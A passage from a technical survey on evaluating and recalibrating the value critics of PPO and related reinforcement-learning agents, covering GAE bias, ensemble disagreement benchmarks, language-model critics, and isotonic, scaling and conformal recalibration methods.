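Using Q instead of A would give the same average gradient, but with much more noise. Suppose two actions return 101 and 99, the actor picks each half the time, and θ is a single number that raises the log-odds of the better action. Weighting by the raw return gives a gradient of 50.5 after the better action and −49.5 after the worse one, an average of 0.5. Subtracting V = 100 gives 0.5 every time. If the critic wrongly predicted 110, the two gradients would be −4.5 and 5.5, which still average 0.5. With complete returns, a bad critic makes the gradient noisier but does not change its average.

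Most PPO agents estimate the advantage by generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which combines the critic's one-step errors:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \hat G_t = \hat A_t + V(s_t).$$

Ĝ is the critic's training target, and λ is a setting between 0 and 1. With λ = 0, the target is one reward plus the critic's discounted prediction for the next state. With λ = 1, it is the full observed return.

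PPO also limits how far each update can move the actor. With ρ as the new probability of the action divided by its old probability, the actor maximizes the average of

$$\min\left(\rho \hat A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A\right).$$

With ε = 0.2, raising the probability of a good action from 0.5 to 0.6 improves this objective, but raising it further does not.

After training, the actor can choose actions on its own, and users often drop the critic. The critic's calibration then matters only for its effect on training, for example through an exploration bonus. If users keep the critic to flag uncertain states, its calibration also matters at deployment.

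### What makes on-policy evaluation harder

The true value changes with every policy update. In the three-cell corridor, raising the probability of moving down from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the middle cell's value from 0.38 to 0.53. An interval from 0.30 to 0.46 would contain the true value only before that update, so each checkpoint needs its own reference values. PPO also fits the critic to runs collected before the actor's update. If the evaluator saves both networks at the end of an iteration, the critic has been fitted to the previous policy. The evaluator can avoid this by saving the critic with the actor that collected the last batch.

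Estimating these reference values takes many samples. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom et al., 2018) used 5 million state-action pairs to approximate the true value function of a single policy, whereas each training iteration collected 2,048. Testing a few checkpoints thoroughly is more realistic than testing all of them.

The critic's targets are biased whenever λ is below 1, because they contain its own predictions. If a critic overestimates every value in a never-ending task by b, its target is too high by

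$$\frac{(1-\lambda)\gamma}{1-\gamma\lambda}\, b.$$

If a critic's value estimates are all too high by b, the targets computed from them are too high by 0.83b when γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the settings that Ilyas and colleagues used. A critic that is 10 too high therefore misses its own targets by only 1.7, so testing its intervals against those targets makes them look far better calibrated than they are. Comparing the intervals with complete returns from fresh rollouts avoids this problem.

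Many implementations also rescale rewards or returns to a moderate size. If the code divides every reward by 50, a predicted value of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.1 becomes a value of 100 with a standard deviation of 5 in the task's own units, and the variance grows by a factor of 2,500. If the code also subtracts a mean, the evaluator must add it back to the prediction but not to the standard deviation. The scale usually drifts during training, so every checkpoint should include it. Some agents, including the PPO agents of Ilyas and colleagues, clip extreme rewards. No conversion can undo clipping, so the reference rollouts should clip rewards in the same way.

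*EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026), a study of critic instability, trained language models on math problems with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. On this scale, a value of 0.2 means a 60% chance of success, and a standard deviation of 0.1 equals 5 percentage points.

PPO's critic trains only on states that the current policy reaches. In *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization*, Bykovets, Metz and colleagues (2022) argue that only states close to the current policy's paths count as familiar, because a network can forget states that the agent no longer visits. A state that the agent visited thousands of times early in training may therefore be unfamiliar by the end, so a count of all visits would be a misleading measure of familiarity. Familiar states also differ between agents, so evaluators should collect them from fresh runs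 of the agent under test and score all other states separately.

Each batch also contains little independent evidence. Ilyas and colleagues point out that each iteration has far fewer complete runs than steps, and that the number of runs falls as training proceeds. If a run lasts 1,000 steps, a batch of 2,048 steps holds about two runs. An estimate of epistemic uncertainty that treats the steps as independent will be much too small.

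During training the actor samples actions according to its probabilities, but evaluators often remove this randomness. Zhou and colleagues, for example, sampled a model's words while training it to answer questions with a search engine, but always took the most likely word in validation. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 60% of sampled attempts. Without sampling it gives the same answer every time, so the value is either 0 or 1, and a critic that correctly predicted 0.6 appears to be wrong by at least 0.4. Removing the randomness can also make a policy fail, as in experiments by Bykovets and colleagues, where agents playing the Atari game Berzerk could get stuck without it. Reference rollouts should therefore sample actions the same way as in training.

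The actor's probabilities do not measure confidence. Bykovets and colleagues note that a low probability for the top action may only mean that two actions are equally good. High entropy, which means that the probability is spread more evenly over the actions, is ambiguous in the same way.

Many PPO agents are trained with a bonus of β times the policy's entropy, which keeps them trying different actions. For a single decision, the best policy under this bonus takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is the action's value. If two actions are worth 1.0 and 0.9, an agent with exact values for both takes the better one more than 99.99% of the time with β = 0.01, and 62% of the time with β = 0.2. Bykovets and colleagues used 0.2 for Seaquest and 0.01 for three other Atari games. In their tests, neither the top probability nor the entropy separated familiar from unfamiliar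 states (AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.53), a flaw that disagreement among several networks does not share.

### How well PPO critics fit true values

Ilyas and colleagues ran an early test of critics on simulated robots, using PPO and a related method called TRPO. On held-out data the critics matched their GAE targets closely, but they were off by about 50% from the true values. Biased targets explain part of this gap, because a critic whose errors are similar in successive states will always be close to its own targets. Overfitting probably explains another part, since the critics' errors against the returns were also small on the training data, and with so few runs per batch a network can come close to memorizing the returns.

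They also measured how much the critic reduced the noise in the policy gradient. Repeated gradient estimates agreed much more closely when the baseline was a close approximation of the true value function than when it was the trained critic. At the usual batch size, the trained critic reduced the noise only slightly compared with using no baseline, but agents trained without a baseline earned little more than a tenth of the reward. A PPO agent can therefore learn well with a critic that is far from accurate, so high scores are not evidence that its critic is accurate. These results are eight years old and come from small networks, with two layers of 64 units.

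Researchers can now also test calibration on the much larger critics used with language models. The state is the prompt plus the text generated so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the reward usually comes once, at the end. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and rewards are not discounted, the value of a state is the probability that the model will finish with a correct answer.

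*Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured this probability directly. The study took 64 responses from a 4-billion-parameter language model being trained on math problems and had the model complete each one 128 to 256 times from each of 19 intermediate points, for a total of more than 150,000 continuations. For values near 0.5, even 256 continuations leave a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.06, so the method can detect large jumps but not small changes.

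In one study, the true probability often jumped within a response, while the critic's prediction hardly moved and sometimes changed in the opposite direction. The study calls this value flattening. The plotted responses were chosen for their large jumps, but a broader comparison of neighboring points showed the same pattern. Critics were also trained on FrozenLake, a grid maze with holes, where the true values are known. Their predictions were smoother and less accurate on larger mazes. The training configuration was kept fixed, so the larger mazes probably also had less data per cell.

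Flattening mainly reduces sharpness. A critic that predicts each prompt's average success rate at every point in a response is calibrated, because its predictions match the observed success rates across many responses. But they cannot show at which step a response went wrong, which is the purpose of token-by-token advantages.

Li and colleagues offer two explanations. Every token in a response has the same target, the final reward R, so the average loss over the response splits into two parts:

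$$\text{loss} = (\bar v - R)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(v).$$

Here v̄ is the mean of the critic's predictions within the response and Var(v) is their variance, so any change in the predictions during the response adds to the second part. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the average loss over many responses is still lowest when the critic predicts the true values. For example, if the value starts at 0.5 and then moves to 0.9 in half of the responses and 0.1 in the other half, a critic that predicts these values has an average loss of 0.17, compared with 0.25 for one that always predicts 0.5. The variance penalty can do harm only when data or training is limited.

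The other explanation is that neighboring states differ by a single token, so their gradients are nearly identical and push their predictions in the same direction. An ablation supports this. Training the critic at only three well-spaced points per response, with one more near the end of very long responses, raised average accuracy on seven math benchmarks from 37.6% to 45.6%. Three randomly placed points gave 36.6%, although they shorten the variance term just as much.

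The sparse critic's squared error against the repeated continuations was 36% lower than the ordinary critic's at 30% of the response, 11% lower at 60% and 21% lower at 90%. The sparse critic trains at these points, so the figures do not show how accurate it is between them.

Zhou and colleagues found a different error, which arises because training can discard responses that reach the length limit before finishing. A critic that never trains on these responses learns the average reward of finished responses instead of all responses. Suppose half the responses to a prompt finish, with an average reward of 0.8, and the others earn 0. The true value is 0.4, but the critic learns 0.8. An evaluator who also discards unfinished responses would miss this error. In a coding task, discarding them for both actor and critic led to higher rewards on finished responses while the share of unfinished ones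 approached 100%.

The critic's training loss is a poor measure of its accuracy. The average squared gap between a prediction and a sampled return is the squared prediction error plus the variance of the returns. If returns are 0 or 1, a model solves a problem half the time, and the critic is off by 0.1, the squared error is 0.01 and the variance is 0.25. Better predictions can therefore hardly lower the loss, and most of the gradient is noise.

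A common alternative is the explained variance,

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G - V)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)},$$

where G is the observed return. It equals 1 for perfect predictions of each return, but even a critic that knows every true value may score much lower. If the model solves half of the problems 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, the best possible score is 0.36. A policy that always succeeds on some problems and always fails on others allows a score of 1. In the coding task, one critic that Zhou and colleagues tested approached 1 only after its policy had collapsed, probably because the returns had become easy to predict. Explained variance is therefore not comparable between policies, and a rise during training need not mean a better critic.

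*Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) reports that critics that output a value in one step do not improve reliably as they get larger. Critics that first reasoned in text approximated values better, ranked them more reliably and generalized better to unfamiliar inputs.

All of these studies test the predicted mean. When the only reward is 0 or 1 at the end of an episode, an evaluator can test the mean p like any other event probability, and an accurate p also gives the aleatoric variance, p(1 − p). The mean gives no information about epistemic uncertainty.

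### Disagreement among PPO agents

Bykovets and colleagues ran the most detailed test of epistemic uncertainty estimates in PPO. They gave PPO several sub-models, each with an actor and a critic. They measured value uncertainty as the standard deviation of the critics' predictions, and policy uncertainty as the standard deviation of the actors' outputs, averaged over the actions or, for robots, over the parts of the action.

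They compared four ways of creating the sub-models, with four sub-models or samples each. Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout work as described earlier, and dropconnect switches off random connections instead of whole units. Masksembles, a 2021 method from image classification, uses a few fixed masks that each select part of one network. A setting controls how much these parts overlap. With full overlap the sub-models are identical, and with none they are separate networks.

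The familiar states came from each agent's own runs. For four simulated robots, the unfamiliar states came from runs with altered gravity, friction or body dimensions, using 50 random variants of 100 steps each. For four Atari games, they came from recordings of human play at advanced levels that the agents had not reached. These states are more realistic than images with added noise.

The average rewards over three training seeds, with ten episodes each, were:

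| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Walker2d | Swimmer | Seaquest | Ms. Pac-Man | Berzerk | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 3,057 | 5,190 | 2,959 | 179 | 3,899 | 2,405 | 584 | 866 |
| Masksembles | 2,674 | 4,885 | 2,328 | 151 | 3,524 | 1,856 | 648 | 587 |
| Dropout | 2,015 | 2,471 | 657 | 78 | 3,445 | 2,169 | 562 | 707 |
| Dropconnect | 652 | 1,611 | 859 | 49 | 3,005 | 1,697 | 638 | 760 |
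| Ensemble | 713 | 989 | 129 | 26 | 123 | 210 | 260 | 270 |

The AUROCs for detecting unfamiliar states were as follows, with value uncertainty before the slash and policy uncertainty after it:

| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Walker2d | Swimmer | Seaquest | Ms. Pac-Man | Berzerk | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masksembles | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.82 / 0.84 | 0.76 / 0.70 | 0.88 / 0.85 | 0.82 / 0.79 | 0.73 / 0.86 | 0.78 / 0.77 | 0.58 / 0.58 |
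| Dropout | 0.40 / 0.37 | 0.31 / 0.43 | 0.40 / 0.68 | 0.87 / 0.62 | 0.81 / 0.91 | 0.93 / 0.74 | 0.57 / 0.63 | 0.58 / 0.60 |
| Dropconnect | 0.74 / 0.63 | 0.54 / 0.47 | 0.65 / 0.28 | 0.62 / 0.48 | 0.67 / 0.66 | 0.77 / 0.77 | 0.58 / 0.68 | 0.58 / 0.51 |
| Ensemble | 0.74 / 0.82 | 0.17 / 0.53 | 0.97 / 0.98 | 0.93 / 0.83 | 0.51 / 0.51 | 0.59 / 0.40 | 0.51 / 0.46 | 0.49 / 0.47 |

Masksembles had the most consistent AUROCs, averaging 0.77 for both scores. It kept most of plain PPO's reward on the robots but lost reward in seven of the eight environments. It also had the advantage of larger layers on HalfCheetah, with 384 units compared with 256 for the other methods, although Bykovets and colleagues write that larger layers did not help the others.

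The ensemble learned very little, scoring 713 on HalfCheetah against plain PPO's 3,057. Its four members collected data separately but trained on the combined batch, so three quarters of each member's data came from other policies. PPO assumes its data come from the policy it is updating. Members that differ enough to give a useful uncertainty estimate break this assumption, and Bykovets and colleagues think the differences kept the members from converging. Masksembles is less affected because its sub-models share weights and so act more alike.

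Ensemble disagreement was also unreliable. The value AUROC of 0.17 on Ant means disagreement was higher in the familiar state in 83% of pairs. On Walker2d the AUROC was 0.97, but the agent's reward was only 129. Its policy had collapsed and visited almost the same few states in every run, so any other state was easy to distinguish from them. An AUROC from an on-policy agent is therefore meaningful only alongside the agent's reward.

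Training the ensemble members separately did not help. On the four tasks where Bykovets and colleagues tried it, giving each member a quarter of the environment steps, the value AUROCs fell to between 0.16 and 0.34. On Swimmer, individual members earned an average return of 171, but acting on their combined predictions earned 0.4. When members swim in different ways, their actions can cancel out when averaged.

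Training each critic with its own actor also changes what the disagreement measures, because each critic estimates the value of a different policy. In the middle cell of the corridor, a critic trained with the always-down policy should predict 0.90 and one trained with the coin-flip policy should predict 0.38. The standard deviation of these predictions is 0.26, although both are correct. Training several critics with one actor would be cleaner, because they would all estimate the same value, but this benchmark did not include that design.

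Bykovets and colleagues write that detecting unfamiliar states mostly captures aleatoric uncertainty, but add that their scores could also count as total uncertainty. By the usual definition used here, disagreement among models is epistemic, because training on data from the unfamiliar states would reduce it. The critics in this study predict only V, so they do not estimate the spread of returns. The benchmark tests only how well the scores rank states, not whether these standard deviations are the right size.

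### Evidential and distributional PPO

*Overcoming Non-stationary Dynamics with Evidential Proximal Policy Optimization* replaces PPO's critic with an evidential one, which gives a variance for V in a single pass. To avoid the instability of ordinary evidential regression, it puts a fixed prior on each of the critic's four outputs. It then carries the variance into the advantage and adds κ standard deviations as an exploration bonus. If the errors at different states are independent, the variance of the advantage is

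$$\mathrm{Var}[\hat A_t] = \mathrm{Var}[V_t] + \left(\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}\right)^2 \sum_{l \ge 1}(\gamma\lambda)^{2l}\, \mathrm{Var}[V_{t+l}].$$

With γ = 0.99, λ = 0.95 and equal variances in all states, the later states together add only 2% to the variance of the current state's value, V_t. The variance of V_t is the same whichever action the agent takes, so most of the bonus works like a baseline and barely favors one action over another. A second variant shrinks the V_t term to about 3% of its size, so the later states count almost as much. Both variants use the total variance, including the aleatoric part, so they can also reward an agent for seeking out randomness.

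The tests used two simulated robots whose joints gradually lost and regained strength, with 15 repetitions per task. The average final return was 2,310 for PPO, 2,881 with the evidential critic alone and 3,074 with the better of the two bonuses. About three quarters of the gain over PPO therefore came without using the uncertainty for exploration. The paper states that it did not investigate whether the uncertainties are calibrated.

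Distributional versions of PPO replace the critic's value estimate V with a distribution over returns. *Beyond Expected Value* (2026) found that giving PPO an IQN critic improved outcomes in conservation planning and made training more efficient. Adding a CVaR objective did not help, because outcomes varied too little for risk to matter. This resembles Prasad's finding that simple Atari games contain few real trade-offs.

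*DFPO* (2026) uses a quantile critic in language-model training and computes GAE separately for each quantile. The spread of the resulting advantages can reflect uncertainty that has already been resolved. Suppose the return from one state is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the next state reveals that it will be +1. Subtracting matching quantiles gives advantages of 2 and 0. Their mean of 1 is correct, but their spread comes from the earlier state's uncertainty, which no longer exists. If the only reward is 0 or 1 at the end, the mean determines the whole return distribution, so any gain from a distributional critic has to come from better training.

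### Language models trained without a critic

Many language models are trained with a policy gradient but no critic. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common example, samples several responses to each prompt. It computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Without a critic, there are no predicted values to check, so "calibration" refers to the model's confidence in its answers. Researchers compute this confidence from token probabilities or ask the model to state it.

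The usual score is the expected calibration error, which can fall during training merely because accuracy rises. A model that is always 98% confident has an error of 0.49 when it is right 49% of the time and 0.38 when it is right 60% of the time. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) makes this point with the example of an 8-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO. The model's accuracy on five math benchmarks rose from 49.0% to 60.4%, and its calibration error fell from 0.311 to 0.248. But its average confidence on one of these benchmarks rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones fell from 0.796 to 0.749 over all five.

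The paper also reports a score for overconfidence alone, which rose from 0.312 to 0.362. These values are inconsistent with the paper's formula, which adds up only the part of the calibration error from bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, so the score cannot be larger than the total error of 0.248. The reported scores may be averages over the overconfident answers only. The rise in confidence and the fall in AUROC are therefore safer evidence that GRPO made the model's confidence less informative.

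## Correcting miscalibrated estimates

Post-hoc recalibration can often reduce calibration error without retraining the critic, by passing its outputs through a simple function fitted to held-out data. It takes little compute and works with any critic that outputs a distribution or an error bar. However, the fit holds only for the policy and states that the held-out data came from, and recalibration cannot add information that the critic's outputs lack.

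### Mapping nominal levels to observed frequencies

Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, set out a procedure that works for any regression model. For a critic that predicts the return distribution, the steps are:

1. Freeze the policy and the critic and run new episodes. Choose states from many episodes and record one complete return yᵢ for each. Put whole episodes into either a calibration set or a test set.
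2. For each calibration state, compute uᵢ = Fᵢ(yᵢ), the level at which the return fell in the predicted distribution. A return at the predicted median has u = 0.5.
3. For each uᵢ, compute the share of all the u values at or below it.
4. Fit a function R that never decreases to these pairs. Kuleshov and colleagues recommend isotonic regression, which averages neighboring points wherever the data would make the function fall.
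5. Replace each predicted distribution F with R(F).
6. Compute the calibration scores on the test set, which played no part in training or fitting.

Take the overconfident critic from the quantile-error example, whose 10% quantiles lay above 22% of the returns. Suppose that for a new state it predicts a normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 2. Two extra levels show what happens in the tails:

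| Nominal level | Predicted return | Observed frequency, now the corrected level |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.9 | 11% |
| 10% | 7.4 | 22% |
| 30% | 9.0 | 38% |
| 50% | 10.0 | 50% |
| 70% | 11.0 | 61% |
| 90% | 12.6 | 79% |
| 98% | 14.1 | 89% |

The range from 7.4 to 12.6 was an 80% interval before correction and is a 57% interval after it. The corrected 80% interval runs from just below 5.9 to just above 14.1. Its ends come from the outer quantile levels, where calibration data are scarcest, so a recalibration map fitted to a few dozen returns can be badly wrong there.

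Kuleshov and colleagues tested the method on eight standard datasets of 194 to 8,192 examples. It lowered the calibration error of a Bayesian neural network on all eight, in the best case from 0.205 to 0.017. For Bayesian linear regression, it lowered the error on six and raised it slightly on two, where the error was already fairly small. The method's guarantee requires many independent examples, and successive states of one run are not independent.

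### Scaling the spread

A map that recalibrates quantile levels can only change the levels assigned to returns the critic already predicts. In the two-quantile example, the Huber loss pulled the critic's estimates in to ±0.67, so the critic gives no probability to a payoff of −1, although half of all payoffs are −1. The fitted map shows that half the payoffs lie below the lowest prediction, but not how far below.

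Multiplying the critic's spread by a constant s repairs this case. The value that minimizes the negative log-likelihood of a normal prediction is

$$s^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \frac{(y_i-\mu_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}.$$

For the coin, every term is 1/0.67², or about 2.25, so s is 1.5 and the quantiles move out to ±1. Scaling needs less data than a map. With 100 independent, normally distributed errors, the estimate of s is typically within about 7% of its true value. Unlike a map, scaling cannot compensate for a biased mean.

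To scale an epistemic estimate, the evaluator uses reference values for yᵢ and has to subtract their noise variance from each squared error, as in the earlier scores. Otherwise, the corrected intervals will be too wide.

A single constant also fails when different parts of the estimate are wrong by different factors, as in Singh's simulator, where the shortfall grew with the length of the forecast. Heiss and colleagues address a related problem for ensembles of classifiers by fitting two constants, one that adjusts each member's confidence and one that scales the disagreement between members. They choose the pair that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on calibration data. On text classification, this reduced the negative log-likelihood by up to 15% compared with existing calibration methods.

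A critic could use the same idea by predicting a total variance of

$$c_1\,\sigma^2_{\text{aleatoric}} + c_2\,\sigma^2_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

In the earlier example of errors that cancel, the critic's aleatoric variance was 1.4 everywhere instead of 1, and its epistemic variance in unfamiliar states was 0.2 instead of 1. Setting c₁ to 0.71 and c₂ to 5 corrects the total in both familiar and unfamiliar states. The calibration set must contain both groups, because c₂ can't be estimated from familiar states with no epistemic variance.

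### Refitting when the policy changes

The fitted map describes how the critic's predictions relate to one policy's returns, so it may not hold once training changes the policy. In the example above, the critic predicted a standard deviation of 2 when the true value was about 3.3, and the corrected 80% interval extends about 4.3 on either side of the mean. Suppose training continues and the critic still predicts 2. The corrected interval contains 97% of returns if the new policy is steadier and their standard deviation is 2, but only 61% if the new policy is riskier and their standard deviation is 5.

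The map therefore needs refitting for every checkpoint whose intervals someone will use. Malik and colleagues refitted theirs after every trial. Refitting at every update is usually impractical for a policy-gradient agent, because a typical batch contains only about two complete runs, so collecting 100 independent returns takes about 50 batches. A more practical routine is to keep the old map and monitor its coverage on recent returns. For 90% intervals and 100 independent returns, measured coverage below about 84% (two standard errors under the target) is a good reason to refit.

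Correcting the predicted mean can take less new data, because it can use single transitions instead of complete returns. Van der Laan and Kallus group states by predicted value. In each group they average the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, make that average the group's new value, and repeat with the updated values. For example, if a group has a predicted value of 7, an average reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, and its states lead only to states in the same group, the value rises to 7.3, then 7.57, and approaches the correct value of 10.

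To test this, they trained a value model on 2,000 samples with the old rewards, then changed every reward r to 2 + 1.5r and fitted the map on 100 new samples. The correction lowered the mean squared value error by 37% and helped in at least 97 of 100 repetitions. This reward change suits the method unusually well because the new true values are a straight-line function of the old ones.

Changing the policy may not shift values so regularly. Two states that were both worth 5 may be worth 4 and 8 under the new policy. A map applied to the old predictions must give both states the same value, and even the best choice, 6, is off by 2 for each. Only further training of the critic can give them different values.

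### Calibrated models of the environment

Malik and colleagues made the best-known early case for recalibration in deep reinforcement learning in 2019. They focused on models that predict the next state, not on critics, and argued that an agent planning with such a model needs calibrated predictions to get correct expected rewards. Suppose an action leads to a good state, with a reward of 1, 80% of the time and otherwise to a bad state, with a reward of −1. The expected reward is 0.6, but a model that gives the good state a probability of 60% estimates it at 0.2, which may lead the agent to reject the action.

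Their proof groups cases by the probability p that the model gave to a particular next state. If the model is calibrated, that state follows in a fraction p of each group's cases. The model's average probability for each next state across all groups therefore equals the state's true frequency, so the model's average prediction of any function of the next state, including the state's value, is correct.

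The theorem assumes a finite number of states and one fixed policy. The model must be calibrated over the states that this policy visits in the long run, and the result is a value averaged over those states. This is a modest result, because an agent could find that average without a model. When rewards depend only on the state, as in the proof, the agent only needs to average its observed rewards and divide by 1 − γ. As the earlier mixture critic shows, a correct average also doesn't help an agent choose between actions.

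Malik and colleagues' experiments gave stronger support for recalibration than the theorem did. They added a recalibration layer to an ensemble of dynamics models, correcting each dimension of the state separately. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the agent came close to the best known return after about 180,000 steps, half as many as the previous leading method needed. On two other control tasks, the recalibrated agent did at least as well as the uncalibrated version. The curves show the best reward so far, averaged over ten trials, so they don't show later drops in performance.

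A simpler experiment helps explain the gain. The agent repeatedly chose one of several options using a linear model's upper confidence bounds. Recalibration made no difference on two synthetic datasets that a linear model could fit. On four real datasets, the recalibrated agent earned more reward, including 604 out of a possible 1,200 on one of them, compared with 208 without recalibration. One would expect this pattern if recalibration mainly compensates for a model of the wrong form. Malik and colleagues concede that an uncalibrated model may work well if it ranks the actions correctly.

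### Conformal prediction intervals for returns

Conformal prediction builds intervals from a model's past errors and makes no assumption about the shape of the return distribution. The common version, split conformal prediction, works as follows:

1. Train a model that predicts the value v̂(s).
2. On n held-out cases, compute the scores |Gᵢ − v̂(sᵢ)|, the absolute gaps between return and prediction.
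3. Sort the scores and let q be the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new state, use the interval v̂(s) ± q.

With nine held-out cases and α = 0.1, q is the largest of the nine scores. If the new case is exchangeable with the others, meaning that every ordering of the ten cases is equally likely, it has a 1 in 10 chance of having the largest score. The new return therefore falls inside the interval at least 90% of the time, however poor the model is.

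The conformal coverage guarantee holds only on average over states. Suppose the model predicts mean returns correctly, and returns are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 in half the states and 1 in the other half. The 90% interval is then about ±1.28 in every state. It contains nearly every return in the low-noise states but only 80% of the returns in the noisy ones. Scores based on predicted quantiles instead of the mean let the interval's width vary between states.

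Reinforcement learning data break exchangeability in several ways. Returns from neighboring steps share most of their rewards. In the extreme case, all nine held-out scores come from one moment and are identical. A new score from another episode then exceeds them about half the time, so the "90%" interval has about 50% coverage. States late in a run can differ from the starting states a user wants intervals for, and the logged policy can differ from the one being evaluated. In a task that never ends, the log also never contains a complete return.

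Gan and colleagues combine their pseudo-returns and weighted random subsamples, described earlier, with the procedure above. They draw 50 subsamples, build an interval from each and keep the returns that lie in a large enough share of the intervals. They prove that as the calibration set grows, the coverage is at least

$$1-\alpha-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|\hat w-w|-\sqrt{2L\gamma^k\,\mathbb{E}[\bar W_1]}.$$

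Here ŵ and w are the estimated and correct sampling weights, and L is the maximum density of the return distribution. W̄₁ is the largest Wasserstein distance between the learned and true return distributions in any state, and k is the number of observed rewards in each pseudo-return.

So the proof gives a lower limit on coverage, which falls as the weights and the learned distribution become less accurate and can be far below 90%. Suppose the weights are exact, returns are normal with a standard deviation of 1 (so L = 0.4), and W̄₁ is 0.1. With k = 5, the guaranteed coverage of a 90% interval is 74% for γ = 0.8 and 62% for γ = 0.99. For γ = 0.99, raising the guarantee to 85% requires about 345 observed rewards per pseudo-return. But when the policies differ, the weights are products of k probability ratios, which become very hard to estimate over that many steps. The theorem also requires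 returns with a bounded density, so it excludes games that award fixed numbers of points.

Measured coverage was much better than this worst case. Gan and colleagues tested a two-state task and a continuous-state task, both with γ = 0.8 and runs of 30 steps. Over 50 repetitions, their intervals had close to 90% coverage with and without a policy change, while intervals taken directly from the learned quantiles had too little coverage. Larger values of k gave wider intervals. Coverage was similar on Mountain Car, a simple control task. These conditions are favorable because the policy changes were small and, with γ = 0.8, rewards after step 30 add almost nothing to the return. With γ = 0.99, those rewards would carry 74% of the total weight.

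### Calibration as a training objective

CEQR-DQN, the agent in *Echoes of Socratic Doubt*, corrects calibration during training. It adds evidential outputs to QR-DQN and trains both sets of quantiles with an extra loss. This loss raises a predicted quantile if too few targets in a batch fall below it and lowers it if too many do. Another term rewards narrow intervals. To choose an action, the agent samples a value for each action from a normal distribution whose variance is based on the evidential uncertainty.

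This method has the same goal as conformal prediction but lacks its guarantee. It estimates coverage on the training batches instead of a held-out calibration set, and the targets in those batches contain the agent's own predictions. The paper plots coverage only for a synthetic regression problem, where coverage fell short of 90% once the test data included inputs outside the training range.

On five MinAtar games with 25 random seeds, the paper compares CEQR-DQN with the agent that Clements and colleagues built from two quantile networks, and it reports scores but not coverage. CEQR-DQN generally learned faster, and its best single-episode score was higher in four games (for example, 199 against 95 in Seaquest) and slightly lower in Freeway. The researchers switched off the games' random repetition of actions, partly because it interfered with the calibration. The scores support the method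 as a way to explore, but they don't show whether its 90% intervals contain 90% of returns, which could be tested with rollouts from saved states.

### When the information is missing

Every post-hoc correction gives the same result to two states for which the critic's outputs are identical. van der Laan and Kallus turn this limit into a bound on the value error:

$$\text{value error} \le \frac{\sqrt{C}}{1-\gamma}\left(\text{calibration error} + \text{refinement error}\right).$$

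The refinement error is the error that remains after applying the best possible function to the critic's prediction, such as the 2 that remained for the states worth 4 and 8. Recalibration can remove the calibration error but doesn't change the refinement error. C measures how far the policy drifts from the states in the data, and equals 1 if there is no drift.

In an experiment on logged data from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, researchers froze a trained Q-network for each of eleven policies and corrected its output on held-out runs. The most effective correction lowered the calibration error by more than 20%, but the one-step prediction error stayed the same, and the error in the estimated value of each policy fell by only about 2%.

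Prasad tried to correct predicted risk differences in MinAtar, most of which rollouts had refuted. The experiments used three random seeds per game. In one attempt, Prasad trained QR-DQN to choose actions by the average of the worst quarter of its predicted returns. The agents scored well, but rollouts refuted 88–98% of their strongest predictions and confirmed none.

A five-member ensemble did somewhat better. Its members learned from the same stored experience, and Prasad averaged their quantiles:

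| | Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest predictions refuted, single member | 95% | 100% | 95% |
| Strongest predictions refuted, ensemble average | 81% | 98% | 57% |
| Real differences confirmed, ensemble average | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Correlation between predicted and true difference, ensemble average | 0.14 | 0.12 | −0.11 |

Averaging probably helps because spurious differences vary from one network to another and partly cancel. If five networks had independent errors, averaging would shrink them by a factor of √5 ≈ 2.2, so a false difference of 0.4 would become 0.18, still well above the smallest difference the test can detect. The gain also looks smaller next to ordinary QR-DQN agents, for which the refuted shares were 84%, 84% and 66%, because the single members of the ensemble were worse than those agents.

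For the last repair, Prasad fitted an isotonic map from predicted to true risk differences on some of the tested states and applied it to the rest. This worked in the control task, where the gambles were real and visible. The rollouts refuted none of the corrected predictions, which included 98–99% of the real differences. On MinAtar, the map passed the test only by shrinking the predictions until no real difference in risk remained.

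For example, suppose the predicted differences in four states are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. If the true differences are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the predictions are in the right order and the map multiplies each by 2.5. If the true differences are instead 0.03, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.02, larger predictions don't correspond to larger true differences, and the best nondecreasing map gives 0.02 to all four states. Its output is calibrated on average, but an agent can't use it to tell a risky state from a safe one.

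Prasad concludes that the MinAtar critics contain no usable information about true risk. This conclusion is a little stronger than the experiment supports, because these games seem to have almost no real differences in risk to detect, so predictions close to zero are roughly correct. Prasad also trained a classifier on 13 features of the predicted distributions to flag the false predictions. It reached an AUROC of 0.92, the same as using the size of the prediction alone, so the shape of the distributions added nothing.

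The same architecture can learn the true distributions when trained on them directly, so extra rollouts for a critic like this are better used to produce new training targets than to fit a recalibration map.
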